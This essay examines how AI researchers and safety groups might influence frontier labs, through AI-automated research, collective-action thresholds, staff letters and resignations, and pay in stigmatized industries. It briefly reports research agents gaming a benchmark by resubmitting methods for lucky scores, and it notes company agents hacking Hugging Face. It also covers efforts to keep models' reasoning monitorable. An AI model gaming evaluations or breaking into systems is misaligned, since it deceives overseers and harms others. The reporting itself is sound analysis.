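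The six were also insiders who worked at two of the leading laboratories and used their employers' computers, so their success supports doing safety research inside such companies at least as much as it supports small independent groups. The method's success also helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers now want to slow down. The method made models more polite and more willing to refuse harmful requests, but it can also teach them to tell people what they want to hear. Safety researchers still disagree about whether the work countered the larger side or helped it.

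### When AI does the research

This arithmetic assumes that people do the work, which is becoming less true at Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without human involvement.

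These figures need some caution because Anthropic used its own model to assess that model's contribution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work") explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation.

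The outside evidence points the same way but is weaker than it sounds. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that METR considers both numbers very uncertain, and that the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

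Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* suggests that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and might one day do the work of 10,000 or more. Doing the work of 1,000 would be the tenfold advantage a small group needs in the contest model, but the rival can use AI too. If both sides become ten times as productive, 200 people against 2,000 still have a 9 per cent chance of winning.

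AI agents may reduce the value of good cooperation between people. Suppose the large side has 2,000 people and runs 30,000 agents, roughly the number working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. The small side has 200 people and 3,000 agents, and each agent does as much as one ordinary person. If cooperation doubles the productivity of the small side's people, its total output rises only from 3,200 to 3,400, and its chance of winning from 9.1 to 9.6 per cent. Without the agents, the same improvement would raise its chance to 17 per cent. Agents run on computing power, so the side with more computers now also has more workers.

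This assumes that agents can replace people. If agents can do only part of the job, human talent could become more valuable. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a research project almost instantly and people do the rest. The project then goes ten times as fast, and its speed depends entirely on the people. Doubling their productivity would double that speed. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code has become a bottleneck.

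A lot depends on how long people remain better than AI models at choosing what to do. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. A judging model preferred the best model's suggestion to what the researcher had done 64 per cent of the time. When the researcher's move had been a good one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

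In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested automated researchers on safety work. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). They searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, had up to eight hours each to propose a method.

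The human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processors it used to train the models, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study that the comparison was unfair to the humans. They had no chance to test and improve their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. But agents can be useful to a small safety group even if the comparison was unfair. At these rates, a million dollars buys about three years of a human researcher's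 time or well over a century of an agent's.

Cooperation also mattered among the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared their results, the share of the sycophancy problem they solved fell from 23 to 17 per cent, although this compares only one run with another. The researchers got the agents to cooperate by giving them a forum and telling them to use it, without having to recruit generous agents or build trust between them. Any company can do the same for agents that work on capabilities.

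Money and access then matter more than character. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power, so the figure understates the effort. That defence will weaken as agents do more of the research, because computing power will then run the researchers as well as their experiments. An outside group can rent agents and test ideas on small open models. But only Anthropic could carry out the next step of the August study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, this closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

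The agents did well on problems that somebody had already turned into a test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much of alignment research instead involves vague questions whose answers people struggle to judge. Automated researchers could therefore produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. The most valuable human skill would then be spotting what is wrong with a persuasive result. A like-minded team may not be especially good at this, just as groups in the hidden-profile experiments weren't when all their members started out favouring the same wrong candidate.

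## Researchers acting together inside AI companies

Capability researchers are probably the hardest staff to replace at a frontier laboratory, so they have the best chance of slowing it by withholding their work. Curi (2026) writes in the Axios report *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best of them are so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers. An OpenAI investor told her that AI companies' chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

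Researchers have much more leverage together than one at a time. When one member of a team of ten resigns, the other nine cover her work and train her successor, but when all ten resign at once, nobody is left who knows why the last three experiments failed. Suppose a team demands a safety test that takes one month. If the whole team would leave over a refusal and their departure would delay a model by three months, the company loses less time by agreeing. If only one person would leave, the delay might be a week, and the company loses less time by refusing.

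Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that American labour law makes it easy for employees to bargain as a group. Even two employees acting together count as "concerted activity", and their employer may not fire them for planning demands or for striking over working conditions. Many safety issues are also working conditions, including whistleblower protection, the size of safety teams and the automation of the researchers' own jobs. A company can fire employees who strike over anything else, but the author thinks it is unlikely to dare when that means losing dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each.

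However, the law doesn't protect supervisors, who probably include many senior researchers, and it doesn't cover staff in London. Researchers' leverage may also be temporary, since it will shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

Researchers have rarely used this power. Many of them want the work to continue. The others often have a fortune in unvested shares, and someone who resigns alone gives it up without slowing the company much. Even people who would gladly leave as part of a large group may stay because they don't know who else would go.

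### The missing second person

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this last problem in 1978. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 5 waits for five others.

Suppose each of ten researchers on a team will walk out once a certain number of colleagues have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 leaves alone. The one with a threshold of 1 then follows, which is enough for the third, and eventually all ten have left.

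Now suppose that the researcher with a threshold of 1 had already taken another job, and that her replacement has a threshold of 2. The researcher with a threshold of 0 still walks out, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to leave. One person leaves instead of ten, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

A failed walkout is therefore poor evidence that the people who stayed didn't care. All ten members of the second team would still be willing to leave if the other nine did. Each could pledge to leave only if all the others make the same pledge, so that nobody has to go second.

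In 2025 an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote on the forum LessWrong that a worldwide halt to capability progress for the next few decades would probably be much better than carrying on. He stayed because he wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence, and he saw his contribution to faster AI progress as a downside. He wrote that he would probably quit if large fractions of people at other laboratories felt as he did, but he didn't think many of them reasoned that way.

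His threshold counts people at rival companies, so support from his own colleagues wouldn't meet it. If somebody at OpenAI is waiting for people at Anthropic in the same way, both could stay in their jobs for years.

But not everyone who stays is waiting for others. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind thought a ban was politically unrealistic and that speaking out could mean losing influence inside the company. This researcher would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees publicly called for every lab, including their own, to be shut down.

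### Two earlier refusals

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The signatories thought the shield wouldn't work and that trying to build it would speed up the arms race. By May 1986 about 3,700 professors and senior researchers and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

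The pledge didn't leave the programme short of researchers. Its managers still received more proposals from universities than they could fund, and most of the money went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors. Congress gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, but still billions of dollars a year, and it lasted until the Clinton administration replaced it with a more modest one in 1993. The pledge may have made Congress more sceptical of the technology, though the budget deficit was also a reason to spend less. Many signatories also gave up very little by signing, because physicists who studied distant galaxies, for example, were unlikely to apply for missile-defence money.

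Google employees had more direct leverage in 2018, when they objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to cancel its contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out using its AI in weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

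The employees got most of what they wanted, but Google gave up little at the time. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and Google's parent company had annual revenue of more than $100 billion. Internal emails did suggest that the contract could lead to much more money. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

A company can make a concession while its staff are angry and withdraw it once they have calmed down or left. In February 2025 Google dropped the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it. Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

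The engineer in that article, Sofia Liguori, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work. She had helped organise a demonstration outside the London office, and colleagues there were trying to form a union. She concluded that petitions weren't enough and that the staff should have gone on strike. But her job was to help electrical grids route power more efficiently, so a strike by her team would have delayed grid improvements rather than weapons. People who object strongly to a project have often avoided working on it, which makes it harder for them to stop it.

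### The letter that brought Altman back

The most successful staff action at an AI company had little to do with safety. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees published a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

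The signatories had a clear financial motive. They had been about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. They also appealed to the mission, complaining that the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors could reply that OpenAI had a non-profit board so that the board could put the mission before the company.

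If equity explained the letter, employees with a lot of shares to sell should have been more likely to sign than those who had just joined. But more than nine in ten employees signed, leaving too few non-signers for a useful comparison. Conformity could also explain many of the later signatures. If 500 colleagues have already signed, someone who needed only 400 to sign before her will sign too, whatever she thinks of Altman. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and didn't want to work for Microsoft.

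The November 2023 letter in which OpenAI employees threatened to quit shows that the staff could overrule the board, but it isn't good evidence of altruism. Signing was also unusually safe, because employees had a leader to follow and new jobs waiting, and they could see how many others had signed. Researchers who want to slow their employer down usually have none of these advantages, and they would be putting the value of their own shares at risk.

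### Letters across company lines

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its restrictions on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands.

The letter's signatories thought officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. In a passage quoted on the software developer Manton Reece's blog, they wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The Anthropic employee had described the same problem on LessWrong. A public letter is a sensible response because it lets people at different companies see how many others share their position.

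Military uses of AI were also a promising issue for researchers to unite around. A 2021 survey had found that machine-learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed their peers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses, such as logistics.

The letter didn't keep the companies together. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, which it said contained similar limits, and Google's classified contract followed in April. Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Pressure from researchers may therefore have had the most effect at the company that was already the most reluctant.

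In July 2026, employees of rival companies signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. More than 1,300 staff at the frontier laboratories signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

That is far more than the 50 people the DeepMind researcher had thought possible a year earlier, but they were asking for something milder than a shutdown, and signing did not commit them to stop training models. They were also a minority of employees. The four companies in the count of safety staff had more than 11,000 employees at the start of the year, so even if every signatory had worked at one of them, fewer than one employee in eight would have signed.

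Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing in September, about two months after the letter. By then OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a researcher's resignation had drawn news coverage, so the endorsements can't be credited to the letter alone. Executives also give up little by supporting a slowdown that would bind every company. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, partly because of these concerns, but that OpenAI also began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

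### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, the capability researcher who gave up his Anthropic equity, announced his resignation in early September. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of staying quiet because "it's happening anyway". According to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

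Two of his colleagues supported him publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee models, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

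Within a week, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. The timing suggests Coxon had some influence, although the hacking incidents had already put both companies under pressure.

In the threshold model, Coxon was the person with a threshold of 0. Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of what he said, but they didn't leave. Zarkesh resigned at around the same time as Coxon but didn't publish his letter until late November. Somebody at OpenAI who was waiting for people at Anthropic to leave could easily have counted one departure instead of two.

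Coxon said METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him, and he resigned publicly days later. METR had produced the report with help from OpenAI employees, including Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. Korbak thus contributed to a resignation at another laboratory by helping outsiders find out what had happened.

### How much influence researchers have

Curi concludes that some researchers have become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the AI safety debate. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a political group that supports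 the AI industry after some researchers openly criticised it.

OpenAI told Curi that its policy views depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies told her that executives were adapting to a political backlash, and that once some regulation looked inevitable, they preferred to shape it. Either explanation could account for the two bills. The cancelled donation is better evidence of the researchers' influence, because they had objected to that particular group, though the backlash could have made the donation unattractive anyway.

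Most people who describe this influence have a reason to exaggerate it or play it down. Employees may like to think their objections mattered, while a company may not want to admit that its staff can change its policy. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks criticism from staff and outsiders has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort. He thinks this is partly because companies fear their employees will decide they are working for the bad guys. He wants Anthropic's staff to oppose a federal bill that the company privately drafted. The draft would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single federal court that the danger was imminent.

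After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft bill that overrides state laws. Wiblin thinks the promised changes still wouldn't let states stop dangerous training. If he is right, the critics improved the bill but didn't get the change that matters most to him.

By November, many researchers seemed to feel less powerful than Curi's article suggests. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes a later Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives disagreed over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted to pause training. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that several employees feared executives had lost touch with the risks and would choose profit over safety. Researchers may influence what their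 companies say about regulation without being able to decide which models the companies build.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been trying to persuade the company to keep its models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can check those steps for signs of misbehaviour. A model that did more of this reasoning internally might be more capable, but it would be much harder to monitor.

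Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, originally a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI came to fire three researchers. In September, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's newest model, and the company began looking for the leaker. It suspected that the three had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

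OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company also said the breach went beyond what the three had described in a public letter. It hasn't publicly explained the rest of the breach. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

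The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says that OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed the company's secrets first. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help, so those two also had a reason to talk. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

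Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong.

Wiblin suspects that the stated reasons were a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at the same time. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Korbak had even written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This is some evidence that OpenAI didn't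 fire them for criticising it in public. It may still have wanted to discourage contact with outside safety groups, as the researchers fear.

OpenAI had dismissed researchers over alleged leaks before. LatestLY's *OpenAI Layoffs 2024* (2024) relays a report that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for this reason in April 2024. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

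Whatever the real reason, the dismissals are likely to make other employees more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang urged employees to take a stand and warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. This warning may prompt some people to act together, but may persuade others that acting is too dangerous.

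The case also weakens the argument that AI companies need their researchers too much to fire them. That argument applies best to capability researchers, because a company that loses them may fall behind its rivals. Losing three safety researchers embarrassed OpenAI but probably didn't delay its next model. The people most worried about AI may therefore have the least power to stop it by leaving, unless they can persuade capability researchers to leave too.

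### Keeping quiet

Employees who can't speak freely will also find it hard to learn how many others agree with them. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration in DeepMind's London office over legal limits on what staff may say. Many had accepted a ban on disparaging the company as a condition of employment. According to *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите* ("Google intimidates its employees so they won't talk about the dangers"), which summarises a Washington Post report, dozens joined a discussion group about the clause. It is unclear whether Google would enforce the clause, or legally could, but one employee thought its main purpose was to scare people.

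*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept a concern to themselves in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity.

These figures deserve little weight without a clear account of who answered and how the agency found them. "AI workers" could mean researchers at frontier laboratories or people who build chatbots for insurance companies. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82 per cent would include someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration.

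A conditional pledge could help even where people are afraid to speak. Researchers at several companies could give their names in confidence to an outsider they trust, who would publish them only once enough people had signed. Nobody would have to speak first, and people at Anthropic could find out whether people at OpenAI were willing to leave with them. Astral Codex Ten mentions a group, the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff, that already helps employees who want to organise. But after the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee might hesitate even to send such a group a private message.

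## How an industry's moral reputation affects who works in it

Anyone who thinks an industry does wrong can choose to work elsewhere without coordinating with others. If enough people do, the industry's employers have to pay more or hire people who mind less. Adam Smith used this reasoning in 1776 to explain the "exorbitant rewards" of actors, opera singers and dancers, whose work was then disreputable. He predicted that if opinion changed, more people would apply and the pay would fall. Acting has since become respectable, and most actors now earn little because so many people want the work.

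### Who sets the wage

The extra pay is a compensating wage difference, like the extra that night shifts or dangerous jobs carry. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, describe the choice with a simple model. A person takes a job if

wage − effort − θ × I

is at least as much as they could get elsewhere. I is how wrong people think the work is, and θ is how much this person minds doing something wrong. The extra pay a person demands is therefore θ × I. Somebody with a θ of zero demands nothing extra, however bad the job's reputation.

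Suppose ten equally good engineers could work in a disreputable industry. Two don't mind. Seven would want an extra $2,000, $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $35,000, $50,000 and $80,000 a year, respectively, and the tenth would refuse at any salary. The industry pays everyone the same, so it has to offer them all the extra pay demanded by the most reluctant engineer it needs to hire.

| Engineers needed | Extra pay for each | Total extra pay | Total they would have settled for |
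|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $7,000 |
| 6 | $20,000 | $120,000 | $37,000 |
| 8 | $50,000 | $400,000 | $122,000 |
| 10 | cannot fill the posts | – | – |

Eight of the ten engineers object to the work, but an industry that needs only two can hire the two who don't object and pay nothing extra. If a scandal made the work seem twice as bad, the extra pay that each of the eight demands would double. The industry that needed two engineers would still pay nothing extra, but one that needed six would have to pay $40,000 more instead of $20,000.

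The last column shows who gains. When the industry hires six people, the two who never had moral objections to the work each get an extra $20,000, because other people's unwillingness to work there raised the pay.

This assumes that any of the ten will do. If the employer badly wants one particular engineer, and she is the one who demands $80,000, it doesn't help that two other candidates are happy to do the work.

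### An experiment with immoral work

To test the model, Schneider and colleagues first measured how much each person minded acting immorally, before offering anyone a job. In 2017 they had 240 people in Zurich play a dice game. The player privately saw a computerised die roll, reported a number to a partner, and earned 5 Swiss francs plus one franc for each point reported, so a player could earn more by lying about any roll below six. A partner who believed a false report earned nothing, and a donation to UNICEF shrank by the cost of treating one child for malaria. Each player stated in advance what they would report for every possible roll. Sixty-six of them (27.5 per cent) lied for their own gain on at least one roll.

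The players then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for the job of advising a client, a passer-by whom the researchers recruited later on campus. The client would pick one of ten options without knowing what any of them did. Nine gave the client a franc and paid for a malaria treatment, while the tenth gave the client nothing and took a treatment away.

In 12 of the 40 groups, advisers had to recommend one of the nine good options. In the other 28, they had to recommend the harmful one and write that it would save the most children. Everyone named the lowest wage they would accept, and a computer hired those who asked for the least and paid them all the same wage. After each round, each group saw photographs of its members and learned who had worked.

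Pay for neutral advice settled near 2.90 francs, including 2.50 to cover a cost that the experimenters charged for working. Pay for harmful advice averaged about 2.60 francs more, and the gap grew over the rounds. People who refused the harmful work watched others earn this money round after round but did not become more willing to do it. More than a fifth of the people who hadn't lied for gain never offered to do the harmful job at any wage up to the limit of 50 francs, compared with only 4 per cent of those who had lied.

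This study can't distinguish two reasons for refusing. Some people may have wanted to protect the donation, since an unfilled post did no harm. Others may just not have wanted to do the harm themselves.

The second study, with 354 people in 2023, separated these motives. Workers hired for the immoral job had to choose a false statement that played down gun deaths among American children, and the researchers then showed that statement to people in the United States. The workers also moved money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun regulation. Each round had four such jobs, and a computer did any that people left unfilled, so refusing a job did not stop it from being done. But a worker who took the job could give up 0.20 francs to reduce the amount moved from 0.60 francs to 0.40. Anyone who cared only about results should have taken the job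 and moved the smaller amount.

| Kind of work | Hired, among people who lied for gain | Hired, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| First study, immoral | 76.2% | 49.6% |
| First study, neutral | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| Second study, immoral | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Second study, moral | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Second study, neutral | 66.5% | 59.0% |

(The figures are the share of rounds in which a person had work. In the second study, the "moral" job was the same task in reverse, with a true statement and money for gun safety.)

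The more honest people avoided the immoral job even when doing so did no good. One participant gave up the session's earnings and left, knowing the donations would be the same either way. This is a reason for caution about what a bad reputation achieves. Refusals changed who did the work and raised its price, but in the second study they did not change the number of false statements in circulation.

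The premium in the second study was also much smaller, at about 0.55 francs. In the last five rounds the immoral job paid 0.95 francs and the moral one about 0.60. One possible reason, based on the supply table, is that 54 per cent of the participants had lied for gain, twice the share in the first study, so a typical group of six included about three people with few scruples to fill four posts. But the two studies differed in other ways, and the experimenters chose the costs, so neither premium is a guide to the percentage a real employer would pay.

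Two results were unexpected. First, the moral job didn't especially attract the more honest people, and it paid no less than the neutral one, so disgust at harmful work affected the labour market but the appeal of good work didn't. Second, people hired for the immoral job paid to soften its effects about 34 per cent of the time, while those hired for the moral job paid to do extra good only 17 per cent of the time. Higher wages may have made generosity easier to afford, since accounting for pay removed about two-fifths of the gap. The researchers also suggest that people doing something they thought wrong wanted to make up for it. An industry that attracts people with few scruples won't necessarily get the worst possible conduct from them.

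Before the first experiment, most participants rated their willingness to work in 20 real industries and for 26 well-known organisations, from the Red Cross to Philip Morris. They answered before the questionnaire mentioned morality, and other people rated the employers' moral reputations. People who lied in the dice game were about as willing as those who didn't to work for neutral employers, but more willing to work for employers with bad reputations. The gaps were no more than about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step on the five-point questionnaire. The jobs were hypothetical, but in the Frankfurt study of finance students, such answers helped predict where people ended up working.

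### Pay in industries people disapprove of

Schneider and colleagues also compared wages across the Swiss economy from 2010 to 2016. They chose 20 industries, including tobacco, weapons, gambling and lending, and had students rate how immoral each one was. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral than average paid about 15 per cent more, after adjusting for workers' age, experience, managerial duties and other characteristics. The researchers worried that they had unconsciously picked industries that suited their theory, so they asked assistants who didn't know the research question to choose 50. The premium fell to 7 to 9 per cent, depending on who did the rating.

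The smaller figures are more reliable, but they are still correlations. Banks and lenders may pay well because they are profitable or demand long hours, rather than because of their reputations. The evidence is also weaker than you would expect from a sample of tens of thousands of workers, because everyone in an industry shares the same reputation, which leaves only 20 or 50 reputations to compare.

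The best-documented pay premium at individual companies is for American executives. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, studied the top managers of large listed companies from 1992 to 2012. Executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earned $279,000 a year more than other executives, after adjusting for company size, growth, profits, risk, governance and other factors. That is 24 per cent of the sample's average pay of $1.18 million (both amounts are in early-1980s prices).

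| Group | Extra pay per year |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | $643,000 |
| Gambling | $196,000 |
| Alcohol | $186,000 |
| Chief executives, all three industries | $388,000 |
| Finance chiefs, all three industries | $247,000 |

The premium is largest in the most despised industry and for the person who represents the company in public, which fits the idea that stigma causes it. The premium for finance chiefs is harder to explain by rare skills, because keeping a casino's accounts is much like keeping any other company's, even if running a casino may take unusual ability. Executives' pay also rose when they moved into these industries and fell when they moved out, so the companies don't seem to be paying simply for more able people. Companies that gave to charity or supported their communities paid a smaller premium.

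The tobacco figure needs more caution than the others. It comes from 220 annual pay records over 21 years, or about ten a year, so it describes the top managers of only a few companies.

Novak and Bilinski looked for evidence of a cause by studying arms makers and sellers before and after the Virginia Tech massacre of April 2007, in which a student killed 32 people. Executive pay at these companies rose relative to pay elsewhere over the next three years. Public disgust might explain this, though it isn't obvious why a campus shooting would raise managers' pay at a missile manufacturer. The period also included two American wars and a financial crisis, which helped some companies and hurt others.

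The effect of stigma on executives' careers is clearer. Chief executives in the three industries held 14 per cent fewer seats on other companies' boards, and those in tobacco held 35 per cent fewer. After leaving, executives had 68 per cent lower odds of finding a new job within five years. If half of other executives found one, about a quarter of these did. Some may have been rich enough to retire, so rejection may not explain the whole gap. But if stigma does harm their careers this way, part of the pay premium compensates them for lost earnings, and even an executive with no moral qualms about the work would have reason to demand it.

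*The price of reputation* (Chen, Shen and Wang, 2023) also finds that managers in the three industries received higher total pay, and that their pay rose faster with the company's performance. By contrast, *Are there any negative career consequences for executives* finds no significant premium outside the United States and no lasting effect on directors' careers. The results may differ because some countries disapprove of drinking and gambling more than others. Smaller stock markets also have fewer executives to compare, which makes a real premium easier to miss.

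### Advertising a good cause

An experimenter can test how a company's reputation affects applicants by telling only some of them something good about it, which is easier than giving a real company a bad name. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry company and advertised for workers in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details. The researchers randomly offered them $11 or $15 an hour, and half of the replies included four sentences saying that the company worked for charities without making a profit from them.

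Those four sentences increased applications by about 24 per cent. Raising the wage from $11 to $15 increased them by about 32 per cent, so the good cause had about the same effect, in proportion, as a raise of $3 an hour. The researchers also estimate that the people it attracted worked faster and more accurately, and cost about a quarter less per piece of work. This estimate depends on a statistical model of how people choose their hours, whereas the rise in applications was counted directly.

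*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) measured how an employer's donations to charity affect the pay workers will accept. Burbano recruited 500 people in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, and told most of them about the employer's donations. Everyone then said which payments of up to 30 cents they would accept for a one-minute task. The employer drew a payment at random and gave the work only to people who had said they would take that amount, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Burbano dropped 66 responses that looked careless or duplicated. Among the remaining 434 workers, those who had read about the donations asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8. The difference of about 12 per cent could plausibly be chance.

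Workers with perfect performance ratings responded much more strongly than others. Without the message they wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, and with it they gave up nearly all of that premium. This would matter a great deal to an employer competing for the best people, but the comparison group had only about two dozen workers with perfect ratings. In a second experiment, on a site where freelancers bid for larger jobs, the message cut bids by 44 per cent. The sample was smaller because it is harder to hire many people for one job there.

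Burbano found more evidence that the workers took the donations as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly than that they cared about the charities. Even a completely selfish person prefers a fair boss. Concern about fair treatment could explain why good causes attracted workers in these experiments but not in the Zurich laboratory, where the employer was a computer that always paid.

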